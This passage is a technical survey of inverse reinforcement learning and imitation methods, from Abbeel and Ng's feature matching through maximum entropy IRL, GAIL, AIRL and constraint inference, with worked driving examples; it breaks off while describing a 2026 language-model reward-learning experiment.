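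Instead of tossing a coin before each trip to choose a policy, a car can follow a single policy with the same expected return as the mixture. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) showed how to calculate it in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*. They used each policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there. In every state, the new policy averages the old policies' choices, giving more weight to policies that reach the state more often. For example, suppose a mixture uses two policies equally often. If the first turns left at a junction, the second turns right, and the first reaches the junction three times as often, the new policy turns left there three times out of four. The car now varies its driving within each trip, but the method still doesn't require it to act like the expert at any given moment.

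### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that each round shrinks the distance to the expert's totals by at least a fixed proportion while that distance is greater than ε. A simpler version, the projection method, keeps one running average of the policies' totals. Each round moves the average along the line towards the newest policy's totals, stopping at the point nearest the expert's totals. The remaining difference between the expert's totals and the average becomes the next set of weights.

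*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identifies the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956. It then applies a known improvement to that method, which removes probability from early policies that are no longer needed in the mixture. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds by more than 100. With the improvement, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), so the same reduction roughly doubles it.

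Rounds only cost computing time, whereas demonstrations take up an expert's time. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

recordings. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return) and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 19,000 recordings. Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each driving style, so the bound is very pessimistic as a guide to practice. It is more useful for the quantities it leaves out. As lecture slides on Abbeel and Ng's work point out, the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states or on the complexity of the expert's policy. It depends on the length of the feature list, and doubling the list slightly more than doubles the bound.

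### Grids, cars and helicopters

Abbeel and Ng's learner needed far fewer demonstrations on the grid than three methods that copied actions. About one in ten blocks of the grid carried a positive reward, and moves failed 30% of the time, sending the learner in a random direction. One copying method repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each block, which helped when demonstrations were scarce. But they never reached the expert's level, because one rule per block is too crude to describe a good route. Apprenticeship learning needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng specified in advance which blocks carried rewards.

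In the driving simulator, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each of five driving styles, then picked one policy per style by inspection, without mixing policies. The table compares the demonstrator with the learned policy on four of the 15 features, measured as shares of driving time.

| Style (demonstrator / learner) | Collision | Middle lane | Right lane | Off the road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
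| Nice | 0% / 0% | 20% / 23% | 60% / 60% | 7% / 8% |
| Nasty | 12% / 13% | 47% / 32% | 47% / 58% | 0% / 0% |
| Right lane, avoiding cars | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | 29% / 26% |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6% / 6% | 0% / 0% | 29% / 27% | 71% / 73% |
| Middle lane, ignoring cars | 6% / 5% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Most of the learner's figures are close to the demonstrator's. The largest gap is in the "nasty" style, where the learner spent much less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator but hit cars about as often. Abbeel and Ng could not measure returns because nobody had written down a true reward for any style, but the experiment shows that the method copies dangerous driving as closely as careful driving.

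Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) took on a harder test, a real helicopter, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*. They recorded a pilot and described the flying with 24 features, including squared errors in position and the squared change in the controls from one moment to the next. The weights that the algorithm produced along the way often gave policies that were unsafe to fly. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees nothing about any single policy on the way to a match, but it meant the team could not try them all on an expensive aircraft. They instead adjusted the weights by hand, looking for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, their first controller for flips oscillated and the pilot's flips did not, so they raised the penalty on changes in the controls.

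The resulting controllers performed the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed. In one manoeuvre, the helicopter flew sideways around a circle with a five-metre radius, keeping its tail pointed inwards. It completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can hold that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

By 2010 the group had moved away from feature weights for this task. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and used roughly the best five to infer the flight path the pilot was aiming for. The reward penalised departures from that path. They could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the helicopter often flew better than the pilot. Combining attempts removes much of the pilot's error because the errors differ from one attempt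 to the next, but it would not remove a habit that appeared in every attempt.

### Beating the expert when the signs are known

A learner whose returns are within ε of the expert's can't do much worse than the expert, but it can't do much better either, even when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed the upper limit by also telling the learner whether more of each feature is good or bad.

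They define every feature so that more is better, for example by counting time spent *not* tailgating. The weights are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst against the expert:

v* = max over policies, min over weights, of [w · µ(π) − w · µ_E].

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner looks for a policy that makes its smallest lead as large as possible. The learner can always secure v* = 0 by matching the expert.

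In the driving example, the expert spends 6 units in the right lane and 10 − 1 = 9 units not tailgating. Suppose a policy exists with totals of (9, 9.5). It exceeds the expert by 3 on the first feature and 0.5 on the second, so it earns at least 0.5 more under any permitted weights. Abbeel and Ng's learner would still try to match the expert's totals of (6, 9).

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It returns a mixture of all the policies found, each with equal probability. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations also grows only with log k, and they believe the same analysis would apply to Abbeel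 and Ng's algorithm.

They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| Demonstrator | Driving policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, indifferent to collisions | Demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Matching | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Game | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Slow, tries to crash and leave the road | Demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
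| | Matching | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game | medium | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are the same, meaning the game version drove the same way with the worst demonstrator as with none, so its good behaviour came from the signs the trainer supplied. Relying on these signs protects the learner from picking up a bad expert's aims, but it also makes them part of the objective. If the trainer gets a sign wrong, the learner may move further in the wrong direction than the expert did. Syed and Schapire recommend listing both a feature and its negative when the sign is uncertain. If every feature is listed both ways, v* is zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

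Even with the correct signs, the guarantee does not determine how good the learned policy will be. Syed, Bowling and Schapire solved the same game in one step with a linear programme, which was up to a hundred times faster in their grid tests. They tried both methods on a demonstrator who cared only about speed, and scored the results under 10,000 random sets of weights. The demonstrator averaged 8.25, the linear programme 8.84 and the original game algorithm 9.83. Both methods had the same theoretical guarantee, but when several policies beat the expert, the linear programme often returned one of the weaker ones.

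### The feature list as a limit on objectives

Any reward these methods infer is a weighted sum of the listed features, so a feature missing from the list cannot become an aim. If the list covers only lanes and distances to other cars, a learner trained only on drives at dusk cannot acquire a reward for dim light. A fixed list therefore rules out some unneeded rewards completely, whereas Ng and Russell's penalty only discourages them.

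How much the list rules out depends on which features the trainer includes. If it includes "headlights on", the learner could still acquire a preference for dusk, because that is when drivers turn their headlights on. Abbeel and Ng note that with a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the learner can represent any reward, so the list excludes nothing. Developers of language models face the same choice when they score answers on a small set of named features. A short list excludes more, but it is also more likely to leave out something that matters.

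Suppose the trainer leaves cyclists off the feature list, which records only the lane and the distance to other cars. The expert normally keeps to the right lane but moves to the middle lane to pass cyclists, and spends 20% of the driving time there as a result. To match the expert, the learner also has to spend 20% of its time in the middle lane, but no feature on the list determines when. It could use the middle lane on empty stretches and squeeze past cyclists in the right lane, and its totals would still match the expert's perfectly.

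Leaving cyclists off the feature list removes their protection and can also create an unneeded objective. The learner may give the middle lane a positive weight to account for the time the expert spent there, even though the expert had no preference for it. A cloned policy might do better here. If the cyclist appears in its input, it can copy the move to the middle lane at the right moment, even if no one listed cyclists as a feature.

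Abbeel and Ng allow for an incomplete list of features. The extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error, in any state, from approximating the reward with the listed features. If the true reward includes a penalty of 0.2 for each step spent within a metre of a cyclist, a learner that is always that close loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 out of a largest possible return of 10. This bound is reassuring only if the missing part of the reward is small, and a trainer who has forgotten about cyclists cannot check whether it is.

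The loss can be as large as the task allows. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes five cells in a row with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The expert goes to the right-hand end and moves back and forth between the two best cells. The learner's only feature is whether it is in the central cell. A policy that goes to the left-hand end and moves between the two worst cells has the same total for that feature, so a learner could match the expert perfectly and still follow that policy. A less skilled demonstration would be safer. If the expert moves between the central cell and the one to its right, the only other simple policy that matches moves between the central cell and the one to its left, which is much better than moving between the two worst cells.

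Haug and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call *teaching risk*. When the learner has some of the true features and lacks the others, the teaching risk is the length of the missing part of the true weights, with the full set scaled to length 1. For a learner that matches the expert on everything it can observe,

loss ≤ teaching risk × distance between the two policies' full feature expectations.

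If the only missing feature is distance to cyclists and its scaled weight is 0.6, the teaching risk is 0.6. In grid experiments, performance varied less as the risk fell, and learners often did well even at fairly high risk, so the bound is conservative. A teacher who added one feature at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most, did much better than one who added features at random. But the teacher has to know the true weights to calculate the risk, and a trainer who knew them could usually write the reward directly.

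A trainer who doesn't know the true weights can look for demonstrations that the current feature list explains badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that tracking uncertainty about the weights is not enough, because a learner can estimate which of its candidate rewards is correct without checking whether any of them is. The paper's method estimates how well the best available reward explains the person's input, and relies less on that input when the fit is poor. The researchers demonstrated it on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it moves.

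If the driver moved into the middle lane when no car was in the way, a learner that examined that moment could detect that none of its features explained the move. Abbeel and Ng's learner would miss this because it records only the total for each feature, and there the move appears only as slightly more time in the middle lane.

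## Entropy, priors and classifiers as limits on the inferred reward

Many policies can match the expert's feature totals, and some include habits the expert never showed. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing the policy that matches these totals and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible.

### Matching the features and nothing more

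Suppose a driver has three routes home: the motorway, the ring road and a back road. The driver takes the motorway on 60% of trips, and the feature list records only whether a trip uses the motorway. A learner that takes the ring road on all its other trips matches the expert, and so does one that takes the back road instead. Either way, the learner has picked up a preference between two routes that the feature does not distinguish. The maximum-entropy rule selects 60%, 20% and 20%. (Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability.)

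The selected distribution always has the same form. If f(ζ) is the list of feature totals along a path ζ, and w is the list of weights, then

P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(w · f) over every possible path, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

To find the weights, the learner makes the demonstrations as probable as it can, by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction of

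expert's average features − features expected under the current weights.

With a weight of zero on the motorway, all three routes are equally likely. The learner's expected motorway share is 0.33 and the expert's is 0.60, so the weight rises until it reaches ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the motorway's probability is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. The features now match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies, and the learner has a single random policy instead of a mixture of several.

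Suppose dim light is on the feature list, every demonstration took place at dusk, and the learner's model allows other times of day. The expert's average for dim light is 1 and the learner's expected average is always lower, so the weight on dim light keeps growing throughout training. Maximizing entropy does not prevent this, because it only removes preferences that are not needed to match the expert's feature averages.

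Ziebart and colleagues point to a partial remedy, which Dudík and Schapire worked out in 2006. If the trainer treats the expert's averages as uncertain, the fit gains an absolute-value penalty on the weights, which is larger for features measured less precisely. The penalty removes weights that a few unrepresentative recordings could explain. With a hundred drives at dusk, it would keep the weight on dim light finite but probably would not reduce it to zero.

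The formula for P(ζ) is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. Otherwise, it can treat a driver as choosing a whole path in advance, including which lights will be green. In Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, the expert chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL.

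An entropy bonus also rules out the empty rewards that Ng and Russell had to exclude. With the bonus, every reward has exactly one best policy. For a constant reward, that policy is to act at random, so a constant reward no longer explains an expert with any preferences. Geist and colleagues showed in 2019 that the same is true for any strongly convex penalty on the policy, and *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) gave a practical way to compute the rewards. None of these penalties removes the ambiguity due to potential-based shaping.

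### A prior over rewards

Another approach is to decide beforehand which rewards are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward R before any demonstrations, and update it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

In this model, the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the best return available after that action and α represents confidence in the expert's skill.

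"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" uses a prior to limit the inferred reward. If most states probably carry negligible reward, it suggests a Gaussian or Laplace prior, which both concentrate near zero. For a task with a goal, it suggests a prior that favours very low and very high rewards, since a few states should matter a lot and the rest hardly at all. In an adventure game, neighbouring states probably have related rewards, and a prior can include that too. The paper also restricts rewards to depend on states alone, to avoid overfitting. Ng and Russell's absolute-value penalty is a special case of this approach, because it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

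The most probable reward is not always the best one to act on. Suppose a trainer considers two rewards, one for good lane-keeping alone, with a prior probability of 0.9, and one that also adds 0.05 per step for dim light, with a prior probability of 0.1. If the driver could never choose when to drive, both rewards explain every recording equally well, so the probabilities don't change however many drives the learner sees. A learner that adopts the most probable reward drops the bonus for dim light.

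Ramachandran and Amir prove, however, that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the average reward, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Here the average includes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 per step for dim light, so the car will wait for dusk if waiting carries no penalty. Averaging can therefore preserve an unneeded objective at a reduced weight. The dim-light term cancels out if the prior makes a liking and a disliking for dim light equally probable, as a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero does.

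In tests on random tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more closely than Ng and Russell's method did, and its policies lost less reward. The experts in these tests were imperfect, which suits a method that allows for mistakes.

The choice of expert model can add preferences to the inferred reward that the expert doesn't have. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, where the first fork leads either to route 3 or to a second fork between routes 1 and 2. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives route 3 half the trips and the others a quarter each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. If drivers use all three equally, the action-by-action model can fit their behavior only by assigning route 3 a lower reward.

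They compared the models on GPS recordings from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, each model predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starts and destinations.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
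|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action (better of two versions) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The maximum-entropy model's lead is statistically significant but small, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route does nearly as well. The experiment's design may matter more for unneeded objectives. The model learned one set of weights for trips to thousands of different destinations, so there was no basis for inferring that taxi drivers want to reach any particular place.

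### The penalty decides what the learner has to match

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out what happens when a learner infers a reward with a penalty on it and then optimises that reward. Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, so that r · ρ is the return under a reward r. Let ψ(r) be the penalty on the reward and H(π) the policy's entropy. For maximum causal entropy IRL, they proved that the learner ends up with the policy that minimises

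max over r of [r · (ρ_E − ρ_π) − ψ(r)] − H(π).

(They write costs instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs.) The first term is the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's lead over the learner minus the penalty on that reward. If ψ penalises a reward heavily, differences in behaviour that only this reward would expose add little to the term. The choice of penalty therefore determines which differences in behaviour count.

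With no penalty, the reward can magnify any gap between the occupancy measures without limit, so the learner has to match the expert exactly in every state and action. That would be ideal with unlimited data. But suppose the driver with three routes uses the motorway, the ring road and the back road on 60%, 35% and 5% of trips, and ten recordings show 6, 4 and 0. Exact matching then rules out the back road. Ten recordings will miss that road about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. In a large environment, the recordings miss almost every combination of state and action, and the learner has to avoid every one they miss.

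The feature-matching methods correspond to a different ψ, which is zero for weighted sums of the listed features and infinite for every other reward. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the first term becomes the distance between the two policies' feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, it becomes Syed and Schapire's game. Differences between the policies that the listed features don't capture are then not penalized.

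| | Motorway | Ring road | Back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's real habits | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Ten recordings | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Learner with no penalty | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Learner with the motorway feature only | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Without a penalty, the learner copies a chance pattern in the sample. Restricting it to one feature prevents that mistake, but it then misses the expert's real preference for the ring road.

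Ho and Ermon designed a third penalty to fall between these. It permits any reward of the right sign, and adapts to the demonstrations by staying small when the reward is clearly high on what the expert did. The first term then measures how well a classifier could tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. This gives a practical algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL):

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
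2. Train a classifier, the *discriminator*, to tell these from the expert's.
3. Use its score as a reward for one small reinforcement learning step, then go back to step 1.

Let D be the discriminator's probability that a state and action came from the expert. The reward is −log(1 − D), and the best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the learner visit that state and action. If the expert takes the motorway on 60% of trips and the learner on 20%, D is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. The reward falls as the learner takes the motorway more often, reaching 0.69 when the shares are equal and D is 0.5. On a route missing from the recordings, D and the reward are both zero, which is 0.69 less than on a route the learner takes as often as the expert. Because this penalty is finite, any entropy bonus is enough to keep the learner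 taking the missing route occasionally.

Ho and Ermon used no entropy bonus on eight of their nine simulated control tasks. Without one, a discriminator with unlimited capacity would push the learner to match the recordings exactly. Presumably this doesn't happen because the discriminator is a small neural network, which gives similar scores to similar states and can't single out each recorded one.

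GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behaviour cloning never got past 60%. The two feature-matching methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged "ant", which shows how badly a fixed list of features can fail when it doesn't suit the task. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL only on a simple reaching arm. GAIL also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

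A learner can match the expert's occupancy measure perfectly and still miss one of the expert's aims. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that a perfect match guarantees the expert's average return under any reward, but not the same spread of returns. Suppose traffic delays the first half of a trip by ten minutes on half of all days, and the driver always arrives on time because he takes a faster but less pleasant road after a delay. A learner whose state does not include the earlier delay matches the occupancy measure by taking the faster road on a random half of its trips, so it arrives ten minutes late on a quarter of days and ten minutes early on another quarter. Lazzati and Metelli address this by letting the policy depend on the reward collected so far.

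### Separating the reward from shaping

GAIL does not produce a reusable reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) observes that the discriminator ends up giving 0.5 to everything, and that a constant reward specifies no objective. Stopping training earlier doesn't help much, because the discriminator's score then depends on where the learner currently falls short. It also depends on the training conditions, which affect how often each policy visits each state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies this dependence as the cause of failures when such rewards are used in new environments.

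Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives the discriminator a particular structure:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here π is the learner's current policy, s′ is the next state, and g and h are separate neural networks. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now implies that exp(f) equals the expert's action probability, so f still contains information about the expert. By itself f would be a poor reward, because it gives high values to whatever the expert tends to do. The terms in h, which have the form of potential-based shaping, are meant to absorb this effect and leave g as the reward.

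The important restriction is that g depends only on the state. In the three-state corridor from Ng and Russell's problem, no absolute-value penalty could recover the reward of an expert who only wanted to avoid state 1. A state-only reward can be recovered there if the expert is noisy. For an expert with noise level 1,

log(probability of right / probability of left) = γ × (value of the state on the right − value of the state on the left).

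If the expert in state 1 moves right three times as often as left, state 2 has a value ln 3 / 0.9 ≈ 1.22 higher than state 1. The odds in all three states determine every difference in value, and those differences determine the rewards up to an added constant. This works because the reward for being in a state is the same for both actions and cancels when they are compared.

The method fails in some environments. Suppose every road on a map leads to a junction in one step and every junction leads to a road. With γ = 0.9, a learner can add 10 to the reward of each junction and −9 to that of each road. On any endless drive that starts at a junction, the discounted additions sum to 10 − 8.1 + 8.1 − … = 10, so they don't change which policy is best. The restriction on g allows both additions because they depend only on the state. If the learner later drives somewhere it can wait at a junction,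 it collects an extra 10 at every step it waits, so the additions favor staying there.

Fu and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the environment. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and require a chain of links between every pair of states. This map would meet the condition if the car could stay where it is. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases that meet the condition but still leave shaping in the reward, and proposes a test on the rank of the transition table for discount factors near 1. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls Fu and colleagues' condition overly restrictive and hard to verify.

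Restricting the reward to states helped in the experiments. In a small maze, the learner watched an expert go around the left side of a wall, and then had to reach the same goal with the opening on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward got there consistently. The rewards that also depended on actions still encouraged the left-hand route, an unneeded objective that became apparent only when the wall moved and blocked that route.

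In a second test, Fu and colleagues trained on the four-legged ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. Optimising AIRL's state-only reward produced a new crawling gait that scored 130, compared with 316 from optimising the true reward. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −59.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also make imitation worse. On a running task where conditions did not change, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that gives the right policy under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. But an expert may also care about actions, as a driver who dislikes sharp steering does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that economic problems rarely meet AIRL's assumptions, which include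 the assumption that actions have deterministic outcomes.

### When a learned reward transfers

Cao and colleagues showed that a learner that must allow rewards for actions can still get a transferable reward by watching experts under different conditions. They assume complete knowledge of each expert's policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how this result can fail with a finite number of recordings.

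The example has two states, and the expert wants to be in one of them. In the first environment, the expert lands in the unwanted state 75% of the time, whatever the action. In the second, the expert is more likely to land in the wanted state, and one action has a very slight effect in one of the states. The two environments look quite different, and they pass the test for identifying the reward up to a constant. But the expert controls almost nothing in either, so the recordings contain hardly any evidence of what the expert wants. The exact opposite of the true reward fits the expert's behaviour in both environments nearly perfectly. A learner with that reward does badly in a third environment, where the choice of action matters.

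They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment hides a set of shaping terms from the learner, and θ measures how differently the two sets are oriented, apart from the constant that they always share. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

constant × ε / sin²(θ/2).

At the largest possible angle, 90°, the divisor is 0.5. At 10° it is about 0.0076, which makes the bound 66 times as large. For ordinary entropy, the constant grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is far too pessimistic to use as a prediction on long tasks. The trend still held in experiments on a windy grid, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the learned reward then worked better with a south wind or with the controls switched around.

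A reward learned from one expert is guaranteed to transfer only to conditions close enough to the original ones. A trainer who can collect a second set of demonstrations should therefore choose the conditions carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives algorithms that select, from a fixed set of environments, where to ask the expert for demonstrations, with guarantees on how many demonstrations are enough.

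### Keeping a known reward and adding prohibitions

A trainer often knows most of the reward already. For example, the trainer of a delivery robot may know that it should reach its destination quickly, but lack a list of places it mustn't go. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) keep the known reward fixed and infer only prohibitions, which can apply to a state, an action or a feature.

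Under the maximum-entropy model of the expert, forbidding something removes every path that contains it and raises the probability of each remaining path by the same factor. If the forbidden paths had a total probability of p, that factor is 1/(1 − p). If none of the N demonstrations breaks the new rule, the whole set becomes (1/(1 − p))ᴺ times as likely.

| Probability of the behaviour before the ban | Effect on one demonstration | Effect on ten demonstrations |
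|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as likely | 1,024 times as likely |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times as likely | about 1.1 times as likely |

If a shortcut through a park is allowed and the robot's operator would normally take it half the time, the chance of the operator avoiding it ten times in a row is only 1 in 1,024, so the operator must have a reason. But if the operator would normally take it only 1% of the time, ten trips without it are unsurprising.

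Every prohibition consistent with the demonstrations makes them at least slightly more likely. Maximising likelihood alone would therefore prohibit everything the expert did not happen to do, which is the same overfitting that exact occupancy matching produces. One remedy, also described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set of prohibitions. But the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features.

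Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time, always choosing the one that excludes the most remaining probability. After any number of steps, the chosen bans exclude at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size. They stop when the next ban would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A ban that excludes a fraction p of the remaining probability reduces the divergence by −ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.01. Their threshold was 0.1, so a ban had to exclude at least about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

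On a 9 by 9 grid, lower thresholds produced more false prohibitions. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the demonstrations closely, but many of its prohibitions were wrong. In a test with people, the method first learned a reward from recordings of people crossing an empty space. Then 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle placed on the floor of that space. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle but also banned three clear cells.

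The stopping rule's drawback is that it ignores the number of demonstrations. If a behaviour with probability 0.01 never appeared in a thousand trips, a ban on it would become about 23,000 times more likely, but the rule would still reject the ban because it reduces the divergence by only 0.01. On the grid, the method missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because nobody heading for the bottom right-hand corner would make that move. Missing the ban does no harm while the goal stays in that corner, but it would if the goal moved to the top left.

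The method also needs every demonstration to obey the rules, because a single trip through the park would stop it from inferring a ban on the park. Later versions, such as the one in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), build on Scobee and Sastry's method. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a common form, which replaces the list of bans with a learned function for what is permitted and alternates between updating that function and updating the policy. It also explains that these methods usually take the reward as known because different combinations of rewards and bans can explain the same demonstrations.

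Even when the reward is fixed, a learner can acquire unneeded objectives from the trainer's model of the situation. Suppose the model assumes that a driver could set out at any hour, so only a tenth of trips would start at dusk. Ten recordings at dusk then multiply the odds of a ban on all other hours, relative to no ban, by 10¹⁰, and the car will not leave before evening. If the model instead treats the hour as given, because the driver finishes work at dusk, the recordings are no evidence for a ban, since it would rule out nothing that could have happened.

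## How learned rewards overfit, and what corrects them

Reward overfitting is present as soon as a trainer fits the reward, so they can check for it by testing the reward itself, preferably in situations the demonstrations left out. Over-optimisation appears only during policy training, as the policy moves into behaviour absent from the data used to fit the reward.

### Right on the demonstrations, for the wrong reason

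Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained neural networks to predict the true reward for each step an expert policy took. This is easier than IRL because the training data includes the true rewards. In one task, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. The network instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 if none is. The two rules give the same rewards on every expert run, since the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

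They spotted this by measuring how strongly each pixel affected the output, and confirmed it with made-up images. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. It gave about 0 when the grid had two goals and the agent stood on one, and a large negative reward when the grid had many goals.

A policy trained on this faulty reward in the two-goal grid did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Covering one of the two blocks still scored slightly better than covering neither, so the behaviours were ranked correctly even though the reward values were wrong. Michaud and colleagues explain that this ranking would fail if the grid contained an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of zero.

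The same thing happened in Seaquest, a video game, where the network predicted points mainly from the score display. In Breakout the display updates one step late, so the network had to track the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest reward much noisier, yet a policy trained on the noisy version performed somewhat comparably. The size of an error in the reward is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do, which depends on whether the policy can reach a situation where the error changes which action is best.

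### When a policy outruns its reward

A language-model experiment shows over-optimisation at work. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, introduced a method called PARED, which infers a reward from example answers using a short list of named features. The list has eight entries:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both given by another language model
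- the proportions of five topics, which a standard statistical method extracts from the words of the answer
- the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), divided by 2,048

The discriminator is a logistic classifier, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its 44 inputs are the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair, and anyone can read the weight on each input. As in GAIL, it learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's own answers. The reward is log D, where D is the probability the discriminator assigns to an answer being a demonstration.

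The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by the language model GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but both shared a single policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions.

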